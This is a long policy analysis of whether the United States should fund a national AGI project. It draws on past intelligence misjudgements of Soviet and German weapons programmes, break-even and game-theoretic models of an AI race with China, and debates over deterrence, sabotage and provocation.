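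The CIA's director told Congress that the forecast was only a few months off, but that was true only of the date his agency had called remotely possible. The large consequences that followed came from the Soviet bomb itself rather than the bad forecast. In April 1950 a government paper known as NSC 68 called for a massive military build-up, and Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South. A correct forecast would have given Truman time to prepare, but it wouldn't have stopped the bomb.

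### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and in 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning such weapons. The convention did not provide for on-site inspections. A few months before signing, the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its programme. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, counts 40 to 50 facilities, including at least seven that could together start producing thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order to prepare for war.

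In April 1979 people in the city of Sverdlovsk began dying, probably of inhaled anthrax, and American intelligence agencies traced the outbreak to an accident at a military site, according to the State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*. The CIA also consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist and prominent supporter of the ban. According to a document collection from the National Security Archive, he doubted both the accident theory and the agency's sources, who were mostly repeating what Soviet doctors had told them. The agencies were right about the leak, and Meselson later led a study that confirmed it.

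One accident couldn't show how large the Soviet bioweapons programme was. Its size became clear only after scientists defected in 1989 and 1992, according to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied the programme to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher, although Soviet documents show that he knew about it. Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, but Leitenberg says no outsider knows whether it ever completely stopped.

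A government can be right not to copy a rival's programme even if it failed to detect it. The Soviets never used their biological weapons in a war with the West. Their delivery systems could reach Europe and China, but not the continental United States apart from Alaska. Even if Washington had known the full extent of the programme in 1975, rebuilding its own biological arsenal would have done little to reduce the danger, because it could already threaten nuclear retaliation. Vaccines, better detection and pressure for inspections would have helped more.

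Moscow probably misjudged its rival too. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, gives much of the credit for expanding the Soviet biological weapons programme to Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who wanted money for the country's badly lagging biology. Ovchinnikov probably argued that the Pentagon would use genetic engineering to make new weapons, although the United States was then abandoning biological weapons. He supposedly said that the Party would refuse money for ten new drugs but would fully support one weapon, though the quotation may not be authentic. American agencies had also fed the Soviets false reports of a secret US programme, but Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials, concludes that the reports did not affect Moscow's decision. The records of the original decision remain secret.

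### How the errors happened

Compton in 1942 and the CIA's analysts in 1948 both assumed that the rival would do roughly what Americans had done. Compton expected a German crash programme because Americans were starting one, and so overestimated the German effort. The CIA underestimated the Soviet programme because it expected Stalin to need about as long as the Manhattan Project had taken, plus extra time for his lack of uranium.

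Planning for the worst case, on the other hand, produces only overestimates. Groves and the missile analysts reasonably feared being surprised, which could have been disastrous, but they let that fear raise their estimates of what was likely. A break-even calculation already includes the harm of missing a race. Suppose the break-even probability is 40 per cent, and an analyst who believes the chance of a real race is 30 per cent reports 50 per cent to be safe. Congress then builds when it shouldn't, because the harm of missing a race has been counted in both the break-even probability and the analyst's estimate.

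Soviet secrecy hid the uranium in the Urals and the anthrax factories. It also hid how few missiles the Soviet Union had, and Soviet leaders' boasts encouraged outsiders to overestimate the number. Secrecy makes any estimate less reliable, but the estimate could be either too high or too low.

People with something to gain made both kinds of error more likely. Groves, Feigenbaum, Ovchinnikov and the Air Force all had projects or budgets that would benefit if the rival looked frightening, while the Army gained if it looked less so. This doesn't make any of them dishonest, and Army officers happened to be nearly right about the missiles. But someone whose budget didn't depend on the answer needed to check their estimates.

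In three of the cases, someone had good evidence before the official view changed. British intelligence had it about Germany, the Army-led group about the missiles, and the source at Bitterfeld about the uranium. The dissenters who were right are easy to pick out afterwards, but officials at the time had to weigh them against others who were wrong. Still, those officials held evidence against the prevailing view to a much higher standard than evidence for it.

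### The warning and the reply

Belfield and Ruhl take the German bomb and the missile gap as warnings about AI. They ask policymakers to be sceptical of claims of a new race, to collect better intelligence on rivals' capabilities and intentions, and to assess it soberly. They also cite the engineer Missy Cummings, who argues that AI advances are fairly easy to fake and that other countries may spend heavily trying to match something unachievable. But in both of their historical examples the US overestimated its rival, and they don't discuss the Soviet surprises.

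Those who worry more about surprises can answer that scepticism has produced errors too. Trachtenberg (2020), in *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?*, recalls how the strategist Albert Wohlstetter challenged the view that the United States was the main cause of its arms race with the Soviet Union, and showed that American forecasts of the Soviet missile force were usually too low in the decade after the missile gap. By about 1970 the Soviets had more ICBMs than the United States. Analysts who had just learned not to exaggerate had overcorrected. Those who worry about surprises can add that a government that overreacts at least has the weapon if it turns out to need it, whereas one that misses a rival's programme gets no warning. The United States could withstand its bad forecast in 1949 because it had already built the bomb, after a false alarm about Germany.

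That last argument is strong, but the Manhattan Project also helped to create the danger that it later protected against. Burr says that spying on the American programme saved the Soviets a year or two. Without an American project, they would have had less to steal and no proof that a bomb could work. The United States also did not lose a race by failing to build in either case of underestimation, since it already had atomic bombs and was right not to want more biological weapons. The two cases show how well a closed state can hide things and how fast it can catch up with the help of theft, so they are better arguments for intelligence and security than for a crash programme.

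### What the five cases can't show

Congress can't use these cases to estimate how often such judgments are wrong, because they are all mistakes, and few people would write about the programmes that American intelligence judged correctly. The list also can't include programmes that nobody discovered, so underestimates may be more common than they look. Other examples could support either side. American intelligence underestimated Iraq's nuclear programme before the 1991 Gulf War and overestimated it before the 2003 invasion.

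AGI also differs from these technologies in how easily outsiders can judge a rival's progress. They can test many of China's best models, which gives them far more access than anyone had to a Soviet missile. But a new AI model inside a laboratory leaves no trace comparable to the dust that an atomic explosion scatters across an ocean. People may not even agree on whether a system is AGI when they can examine it. Washington is roughly where Kent was in 1961, with good measurements of performance but poor evidence about what the other government has decided to do.

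The most important difference between these cases and AGI may be time. It took about two and a half years to correct the fear of a German bomb, nearly four to correct the belief in a missile gap, and about 18 to uncover the Soviet biological programme. If AGI is two or three years away, evidence that arrived that slowly would come too late to affect the decision.

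## What would be lost if China were racing and the United States did not build?

The loss could be enormous, mainly because AI might improve itself so fast that a Chinese lead of a few months became permanent. If progress is slower, nuclear weapons and a large advantage in chips would do a good deal to protect the United States even if China built AGI first. In either case, the government could prevent much of the harm without a national project, which lowers the loss from a missed race (M in the decision table, 25 in the base example).

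### The case for a very large loss

Aschenbrenner expects automated researchers to speed up work on weapons as much as work on AI, so the first country to have them would soon have a military a generation ahead of its rivals. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, when an American-led coalition with much better technology destroyed a large part of Iraq's army in about 100 hours of ground fighting. The same systems could run factories and companies, so the leader's economy would also grow faster and pay for more weapons. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites a Reuters report of President Trump expressing a similar view, that "whoever wins AI wins".

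One fear is that the loss would be permanent, because AGI could keep an authoritarian government in power indefinitely. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials to obey them, and have fallen when enough of these people refused. A government with AGI could replace these people with machines that always followed orders, and could search everyone's messages for signs of dissent. If such a government dominated the world, no free country would remain to outlast it.

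But part of that harm would happen whoever was first. If China built AGI a year after the United States, its government could still use it to watch and police its own people, unless the Americans used their lead to prevent that. M should therefore count only the control China would gain over other countries by being first. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances would stop mattering.

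### Would nuclear weapons protect the loser?

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, thinks America's nuclear weapons would still protect it if China gained a lead from AGI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that nuclear weapons changed war because they let a country destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of America's population and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally, but today North Korea's bombs make it quite secure against invasion. If America's huge lead in wealth and weapons can't overcome North Korea's arsenal, China's lead from AGI is unlikely to overcome America's much larger arsenal.

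To escape nuclear retaliation, the country with AGI would have to destroy its enemy's nuclear weapons all at once or stop nearly all of them from arriving. A disarming strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole plan beforehand, so even a superintelligence would struggle to estimate the odds of success. The defender could also add decoys, move its weapons at random, and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield wouldn't be enough, because a bomb could arrive by other means. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and small nuclear devices could travel the same way.

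Fearon's argument doesn't rule out serious losses short of conquest. AGI could make ordinary missiles much better at finding targets, which might help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more has an advantage even if its army is weaker. China may well be the side that cares more about Taiwan, with or without AGI. He is more worried about terrorists using AGI to make biological weapons, but that danger doesn't depend much on which country builds AGI first.

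People who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that Fearon gives the defender too much time. New submarines take years to build. If AI let China do decades of research in a year or two, China might learn to track the existing submarines before anyone in Washington knew of the threat. Aschenbrenner had already imagined AI locating hidden submarines and launchers, and swarms of tiny drones sabotaging nuclear forces. An attacker might not need to be certain of success, either. Fearon accepts that better odds of a successful first strike would be dangerous, chiefly in a crisis where each side feared that the other was about to attack.

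His best answer is that after a weapon is invented, somebody still has to build the factories, produce it in quantity and teach an army to use it, and faster thinking speeds up only some of that work. He also sees a problem with racing, because if AGI could do anything the laws of physics allow, such as controlling the minds of a country's leaders, it would be unsafe to trust anyone with it, including one's own government.

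Fearon is probably right about the first few years after AGI, since an explosion would have to transform factories and armies as well as laboratories to prove him wrong. If deterrence and slow production cut the harm of a Chinese victory from 100 to 40, M falls from 25 to 7, and the break-even probability of a real race rises from 29 to 59 per cent. But a fairly small chance that he is wrong restores most of the loss. Suppose an explosion would make the harm 300, and its chance is one in five. The average harm is then 92, and break-even is back at about 31 per cent. (The same explosion would also make American haste more dangerous, which would push break-even up again.)

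### What would the winner do next?

*'Winning' AI Arms Races*, by the essayist Gwern, asks American advocates exactly what they would do if the United States reached AGI a year before China. They could try to wreck China's AI programmes by hacking, or ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. They could also bribe the Chinese government with a licence to their AGI, or just enjoy a year of very fast economic growth until China's own AGI arrived. Gwern expects a real government to choose something easy that doesn't solve the problem. The mathematician John von Neumann's plan to drop nuclear bombs on Moscow could in theory have kept the United States supreme, but nobody was ever going to carry it out.

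Aschenbrenner proposes that once China can see it has lost the race, the United States should offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting safety rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei would use the time gained by a US lead to make AI safer. Both plans are reasonable, but China would probably still end up with AGI under either one.

Gwern's question matters even more for M if we ask it about a Chinese victory. Beijing would also have to decide how to use its year's lead, and bombing American data centres would be at least as dangerous for China as bombing Chinese ones would be for the United States. If neither government would stop the other from catching up, both would end up with AGI, and the United States would lose only what China had taken in the meantime, which might include Taiwan. The loss would be much larger if Chinese leaders would do things to keep their lead that no American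 president would. Advocates generally assume they would, but give little evidence.

China would also have fewer chips to run its AGI on. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026), of the research organisation Forethought, estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the ratio at 16 to 1, and the import figures given earlier imply about 7 to 1. If both countries had equally good AGI, the United States could run about nine times as many copies, which Parrack thinks is enough to set several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker. A Chinese laboratory that finished six months early would have a small AI workforce for those six months and would then face a much larger one. It could avoid being outnumbered only if its AI quickly learned to do the same work with about a ninth of the computing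 power.

### A lead as time for safety

Like Aschenbrenner, Amodei values a long lead because it leaves time for safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026 because it now helps build its own successors. He wants companies to slow down enough for safety work to keep up, and thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. But he also says, in a passage Qian quotes, that how far democracies can slow down "will be limited by the lead" their companies have over authoritarian states, so he wants that lead to be as large as possible.

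David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, would keep all of the US lead over China, whereas Amodei would give up some of it. 80,000 Hours quotes Sacks's view that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

If Amodei is right, a missed race can do harm even when American companies win it, because a narrow win would leave them little time for safety checks. The base example omits this harm because it counts only who is first. Suppose a national project would lengthen the lead, and the extra caution this allowed would be worth 10 units in the 60 per cent of real races that American companies would win anyway. M then rises from 25 to 31, and break-even falls from 29 to 24 per cent. That gain disappears if the government builds up a lead and then refuses to use it for safety checks.

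Amodei would like a year or two, but the American lead is only about seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. They train on the answers of American models, adopt methods that American laboratories have already shown to work, and buy similar training material for less. ChinaTalk estimates that without these advantages they would be 13 to 14 months behind. An American slowdown would leave them less to learn from, so the United States could slow down for more than seven months before losing its lead.

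Parrack thinks the months matter less than the chips. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. The American laboratory could then match China's pace with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety and security. He calls his analysis preliminary, and it depends on the United States keeping its chip advantage.

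Anthropic has started to give up some of its own lead for caution. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next leading model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. Amodei also seems less worried about China in his second essay on pacing, from November 2026. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports his argument that the American advantage is big enough to allow reasonable precautions. If he is right, the existing lead already leaves time for the most useful precautions, and the months that a megaproject might add would be worth less.

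### What would a national project add?

Without a megaproject, the United States would still have many of its advantages over China. American companies would still spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and Washington would still have its allies and its export controls. China depends on foreign suppliers for the best chips and the machines that make them. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant factor in China's progress that the United States could control. Anthropic's policy paper setting out two scenarios for 2028 says the task is largely to avoid squandering the advantage democracies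 already have. The company would gain from keeping chips away from its Chinese competitors, but it would also gain from government money for AI, and here it is asking for something much cheaper.

Export controls have gaps that a megaproject wouldn't close. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* explains that Chinese companies can rent the best American chips remotely, from data centres in Southeast Asia. If Washington cracked down, Beijing might retaliate by restricting exports of the rare earths that American missiles and drones need.

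| What a project could add | Could Washington get it without one? |
|---|---|
| Security against theft | Mostly, by helping companies to guard their models |
| Pooled computing power | Only in part |
| Electricity | Yes, through faster permits and new power stations |
| Legal authority for companies to coordinate | Yes, through an exemption from antitrust law |
| Research that companies neglect | Yes, through grants |

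Security is probably the most valuable of these, because China's best chance of winning depends on theft. Parrack, citing RAND research from 2024, says the leading laboratories are not on track to protect themselves against a hostile state and would probably need help. A national project could move them into guarded sites, but the government could also give companies secure buildings, counter-intelligence officers and strict rules without taking over their research. Suppose this help alone would cut China's chance of winning from 40 to 25 per cent, and a full project would cut it to 10. Only the last 15 points would then count as a benefit of the project, so M falls to 10 and break-even rises to 50 per cent.

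Companies can't easily coordinate a slowdown by themselves, and Amodei says some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. A national project would solve this by putting everyone under one management. Relaxing antitrust law, as Congress did for computer companies in 1984, would be a less drastic solution.

Pooling chips is the strongest reason for an actual megaproject. Merging five equal laboratories would give the project five times the computing power of each. In Parrack's figures, 3.5 times the computing power makes research 1.9 times as fast, so speed seems to rise roughly with the square root of computing power. Five times the power would then make research about 2.2 times as fast. But the merger would take time. If it halved the laboratories' speed for the first year, the project would need about 17 months to catch up with a laboratory that had stayed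 separate. By the end of the second year, it would be about eight months ahead.

That estimate is too favourable to the project. The laboratories already copy each other's discoveries and try several approaches at once, so a merger would lose some of the benefit of competition. Japan's Fifth Generation project showed the risk of a country committing itself to one technical route. Hiring could also suffer, because a secret project would need people with security clearances. According to Qian, researchers of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of the top AI researchers in the United States in 2025. Many of them would be unable to get a clearance or unwilling to try.

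Chessen and Martell also fear that secrecy would destroy public trust in AI. Nuclear power has killed only 11 people in the United States in 70 years, by their count, but its association with nuclear weapons made the public afraid of it. They think that trying to keep knowledge about AGI secret would probably fail and would slow American progress. ChinaTalk's estimate suggests that secrecy would also do some good, because Chinese companies might fall another seven months behind if they couldn't follow American ones so closely. American companies could get part of this benefit by waiting longer to release new models.

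### How late could the United States start?

A missed race would be much less serious if Washington could start late and still recover. Until someone builds AGI, the deadline for starting depends on how long the project would take to overtake the companies, which was 17 months in the merger example. If AGI were three years away, the government could wait about 19 months and still finish no later than the companies would have. If AGI were one year away, it would already be too late to merge the laboratories, and doing so would help China. Short timelines make a Chinese race more frightening but leave a megaproject less time to make up for the disruption it causes. Better security and tighter chip controls could work sooner because they don't require reorganising the research.

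The United States might still catch up after China reached AGI, as the Soviet Union did after the first American atomic bomb. If China were six months ahead but American research were 1.9 times as fast because of its chips, the United States would gain 0.9 months on China every month and draw level in about seven months. It would also know that AGI was possible, although a Chinese state project would presumably hide how it had been done.

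An intelligence explosion would reverse this result. If AGI made China's research five times as fast as before, the Americans would fall behind by about three more months' worth of progress every month. Even a merged American project, running at about four times China's old speed, would keep falling further behind. The Americans would have to steal the Chinese system or hope that a chip shortage held China back.

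The value of a late start also depends on whether Washington would notice the race in time. Suppose a late project would cut China's chance of winning from 40 to 25 per cent, while a project begun now would cut it to 10 per cent. If the government was certain to notice in time, M would fall from 25 to 15, after counting the cost of the late project, and break-even would rise to 40 per cent. If it had only an even chance of noticing in time, M would be 20 and break-even 33 per cent. If it was certain to notice too late, M would stay at 25 and break-even at 29 per cent.

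## Would a US project provoke China to race or to retaliate?

A US project could provoke China, and the likelihood of that strongly affects whether the United States should build one. The break-even calculation has so far treated China's choice as fixed. If a megaproject would push a hesitant Chinese government into racing, a false alarm does much more harm than the earlier figures allow. Beijing has usually answered American pressure with trade restrictions and more money for chips, and has not publicly started a crash programme for AGI. However, it has not yet faced an American crash programme that would give it a reason to do so.

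### Deterrence or a spiral?

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma, in which one state arms to protect itself, another feels threatened and arms too, and the first takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that states are more likely to cooperate when they would lose little by being exploited and gain little by exploiting others, when mutual restraint is worth a lot, and when each expects the other to hold back. If AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage, as some people think, the first condition fails, because the side that held back could lose everything.

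Jervis had earlier described two opposite ways for states to blunder into war. In both, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a government adopts a policy because it wrongly expects the other side to comply. In the deterrence model, the government is too soft, and an aggressive rival sees its concessions as weakness and demands more. In the spiral model, it is too tough, and a frightened rival sees its threats as preparation for an attack and arms itself. A policy that would work in one situation often makes the other worse, according to the same notes.

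A US AGI project would be most likely to deter China if the Chinese government already wanted AGI to dominate other countries and thought it could win only because the United States was complacent. Faced with a well-funded American project, that government might decide the race was hopeless and spend the money on something else. An escalating spiral is more likely if Chinese leaders mainly want AI for growth and control at home but fear what an American government would do with AGI. They couldn't safely assume that a US project was defensive, because an AI that finds software flaws to fix them can also exploit them.

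The public evidence fits the second description better, since Chinese policy mostly promotes AI applications and Chinese security officials write a lot about foreign AI. But the theoretical literature gives little guidance on when each model will dominate, according to Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for general readers.

Reassurance also has limits. Other notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use "spiral" only for conflicts driven by misperception, and treat conflicts over real security threats separately. If AGI would let its owner disarm everyone else, Chinese fear of an American project would be accurate, and better communication wouldn't remove it.

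### When does it pay to race?

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model the race as a simple game in which the United States and China each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country finishes first with probability x, where x is below 0.5. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as war, misuse or an AI that nobody controls.

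Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3. The expected payoffs to the United States are then as follows.

| | China keeps to baseline | China accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| US keeps to baseline | 60 | 44 − c |
| US accelerates | 76 − c | 60 − c |

If China accelerates, accelerating too gains the United States 16, because both countries suffer the loss c whatever the United States does. If China keeps to baseline, accelerating gains the United States 16 − c, because American haste creates the danger. The 16 is the increase in the chance of being first multiplied by the value of being first, (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 0.2 × 80.

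When that product is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With c at 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both therefore accelerate and get 50 each, though each would get 60 if both held back.

When c is larger than the product, the game is a coordination game, in which each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With c at 20, for example, a country gets 60 if both hold back and 56 if it accelerates alone. If its rival accelerates, the country gets 40 by accelerating too and 24 by holding back.

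Abraham and colleagues don't calculate how sure a country has to be, but the answer follows from their payoffs. Let q be the probability that China accelerates. By accelerating, the United States always gains (0.5 − x)(A − B), but with probability 1 − q it also brings on a danger that nobody would otherwise have created. In a coordination game, accelerating therefore pays only if

q > 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c.

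The threshold is 20 per cent when c is 20 and 60 per cent when c is 40. The more dangerous a race would be, the more certain a government should be that its rival is already racing before it joins in. The threshold also depends on how much acceleration helps. If x were 0.4 instead of 0.3, the gain would halve to 8, and the threshold at c = 20 would triple to 60 per cent.

If c is fixed, joining a race adds no danger once the other side has started. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption, which favours racing, among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that c is 20 if one country accelerates and 30 if both do. The United States then gains only 6 by matching China, and the threshold doubles from 20 to 40 per cent. If c is instead 40 when both accelerate, the United States does better to hold back even when China is certain to race.

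The two governments in the model also agree about how dangerous a race would be. If they disagree, the less worried one can make accelerating the better choice for the other. Suppose Washington puts c at 40 and Beijing puts it at 10. Beijing will accelerate whatever Washington does, so with a fixed c Washington should accelerate too, even though it considers the race far more dangerous. The *Qiushi* article on threats to human survival therefore matters for American policy. If Chinese leaders believed the article, they would be more likely to hold back when the United States did.

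Real governments can change course, so Abraham and colleagues add a version in which the countries keep investing until one of them builds AGI. In this version, restraint can survive even if a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, provided that careful development yields more than accelerating alone until AGI arrives. With c at 10, a country that accelerates against a cautious rival gains 6 units if AGI arrives. To outweigh that gain, careful development has to yield only about 0.7 units a year more than accelerating if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year, but 6 units more if the chance is 50 per cent. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI approaches. Governments also have to be able to detect cheating to punish it.

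### How provocation changes the break-even

In the base example, F (the loss from a false alarm) is 10, M (the loss from a missed race) is 25, and break-even is 29 per cent. Suppose that building has a 0.4 probability of turning a non-racing China into a racer, and that the resulting race does 50 units of harm. The expected extra harm is 0.4 × 50, or 20, which raises F from 10 to 30 and break-even to 30/(30 + 25), or 55 per cent.

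Fifty units is a lot of harm. In the base example, China beats a megaproject only 10 per cent of the time, which accounts for 10 units. The other 40 would have to come from a greater danger of war or of losing control of AI, so someone who thinks those dangers are small should use a lower figure.

| Chance that building provokes a race | Break-even if that race costs 10 | Break-even if it costs 50 |
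|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 38% |
| 20% | 32% | 44% |
| 40% | 36% | 55% |

These figures assume that China isn't racing in any false alarm, but false alarms also include cases where China is already racing and can't win, so a US project couldn't provoke it to start. In the earlier example, there is a 60 per cent chance that China is racing and, if it is, an even chance that it could win. The chance of a false alarm is therefore 70 per cent, and 30 of those percentage points are cases where China is racing but can't win. If only the other 40 points can turn into a new race, the average extra harm is about 11, and break-even is 46 per cent instead of 55.

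Deterrence would lower the break-even, but by less. If a megaproject always persuaded a racing China to give up, the loss from building in a real race would fall from 15 to 10, the same as for a false alarm. M would rise only from 25 to 30, and the break-even would fall from 29 to 25 per cent. The effect is small because the project cuts China's chance of winning to 10 per cent even without deterrence.

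A race that the United States provoked would be easy to mistake for one it had foreseen. If Congress funded a megaproject in 2027 and China announced its own in 2028, many people in Washington would say they had been right to expect a race, even though critics had predicted that the US project would provoke one.

### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) grants advocates of a race their two main assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give its first owner a military advantage decisive enough to overcome nuclear deterrence. The second is that governments care above all about survival and understand what superintelligence could do. The paper argues that anyone who believes this should also expect an American project to be extremely dangerous, because Beijing would see it as a threat to the Chinese state's survival. Beijing might then attack data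 centres or chip factories before the project finished, using hackers, conventional weapons or, in the worst case, a limited nuclear strike.

They see only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have nobody to race. The United States might hide its progress, but China could watch its electricity use, supply chains and researchers. Or China might think its chance of winning the race was good enough that an attack wasn't worth the risk. But then the race would be close, and the United States wouldn't have the spare months that Aschenbrenner wanted to spend on safety.

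Espionage creates a similar problem. If China can steal the project's research, it can keep up, and the United States will have paid to speed up its rival. If the United States prevents the theft, China has more reason to attack. This is a difficulty for advocates who value a megaproject mainly for its security. It also applies, less strongly, to helping private laboratories guard their models.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those numbers, racing is the better choice only if the chance that the rival races is above about 89 per cent. RAND's payoffs, which are also illustrative, can give a threshold of 20 per cent. Washington therefore has to estimate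 how bad a race would be before it can decide whether to hold back, even if it knows that it is in a coordination game.

Katzke and Futerman recognise why a government might gamble. In one of their examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally bad, a government that cares mainly about national survival will build. They propose an agreement not to build, with inspections. On these figures, the agreement would only have to cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent.

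Their argument doesn't apply to people, such as Chessen and Martell, who reject the idea of a decisive advantage. The first of the three ways to avoid war also has a gap. If the US government wanted to hurry because China didn't yet understand superintelligence but probably would in a few years, it would be unwise to announce a Manhattan Project.

### Would China sabotage the project?

The best-known argument that rivals would attack an AGI project comes from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, former head of Google; and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary of their 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep control of it and be able to threaten its rivals' security, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage the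 project in either case. They might start with covert hacking and go as far as bombing data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks calls an American "AI Manhattan Project" ill-advised. He and his co-authors still argue in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* that the United States should threaten to retaliate against any rival's attempt at superintelligence and build up its ability to launch cyberattacks.

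This would also let Washington respond to a real race by trying to stop a Chinese project instead of outrunning it. If the threat alone cut China's chance of winning to 25 per cent, as better security did in an earlier example, break-even would again rise to 50 per cent.

Chinese sabotage would require several steps, none of them certain. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines these steps and gives the first about a 70 per cent chance. It predicts that Beijing will understand AI's strategic importance much better in the coming years, though Chinese officials may still find talk of decisive advantages too futuristic. Even if two further steps were each 70 per cent likely, the chance of all three would be only about one in three.

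Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either country could get far enough ahead to justify such an attack, since the United States and China are probably only months apart. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* answers that the most likely path to dominance is AI research that no longer needs humans, which could turn a small lead into a large one. If so, China would have a much stronger reason to attack just as that research began, but might have little time to notice it.

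Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are also unsure whether a race would lead to preventive war. They warn that it could end in an American defeat, a war, or the loss of human control over AI, but they give reasons to doubt that a government would start a war to stop a rival's AI project. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not be enough to stop the work, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power for doing something that looks harmless. They think the danger would be much greater if the rival's AI were visibly improving itself, since the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China and the United States could already go to war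 over it.

A megaproject could be both a more tempting target and harder to sabotage quietly. Katzke and Futerman note that concentrating the work in a few secure places would make it more vulnerable to a single attack. A rival that can slow a project with a computer virus also has less reason to start a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, missiles might be the only threat left, which would make deterrence dangerously unstable.

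In the volume on the AGI race by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller describes three kinds of ways a government can prevent such attacks: make them less likely to succeed, threaten to punish them, or give the rival something it would lose by attacking, such as shared technology. Threats work poorly against covert sabotage because the victim may not know whom to punish. Mueller also points out that leaders' beliefs about the technology matter more than its actual capabilities. Even if Fearon is right that AGI couldn't overcome a nuclear deterrent, a Chinese leader who thought it could might still attack.

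China would probably spy on a megaproject and might well hack it, but an open attack seems unlikely. The break-even point is very sensitive to how unlikely an attack is, and nobody can reliably tell a 2 per cent chance from a 0.2 per cent chance. If a megaproject added a 2 per cent chance of a war ten times as bad as a Chinese victory, the expected harm would be 20 units whether or not China was racing. F would then rise to 30, M would fall to 5, and break-even would be 86 per cent. If the added chance were 0.2 per cent, break-even would be 34 per cent.

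### Could going faster be safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, takes nearly the opposite view in her chapter of the volume. She thinks crises happen mainly because states don't know what their rivals can do, intend to do or will tolerate. She therefore sees the period of uncertainty before AGI arrives as the most dangerous time, and thinks a fast, visible advance would shorten it. Once AGI arrives, it might help keep the peace. For example, a government considering a blockade could use it to simulate how the other side would interpret the move and where the crisis might spread.

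Her historical example doesn't support the argument very well. She cites the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other. But these crises came after the atomic bomb was built, which suggests that the years after a powerful weapon arrives can be as dangerous as the years before.

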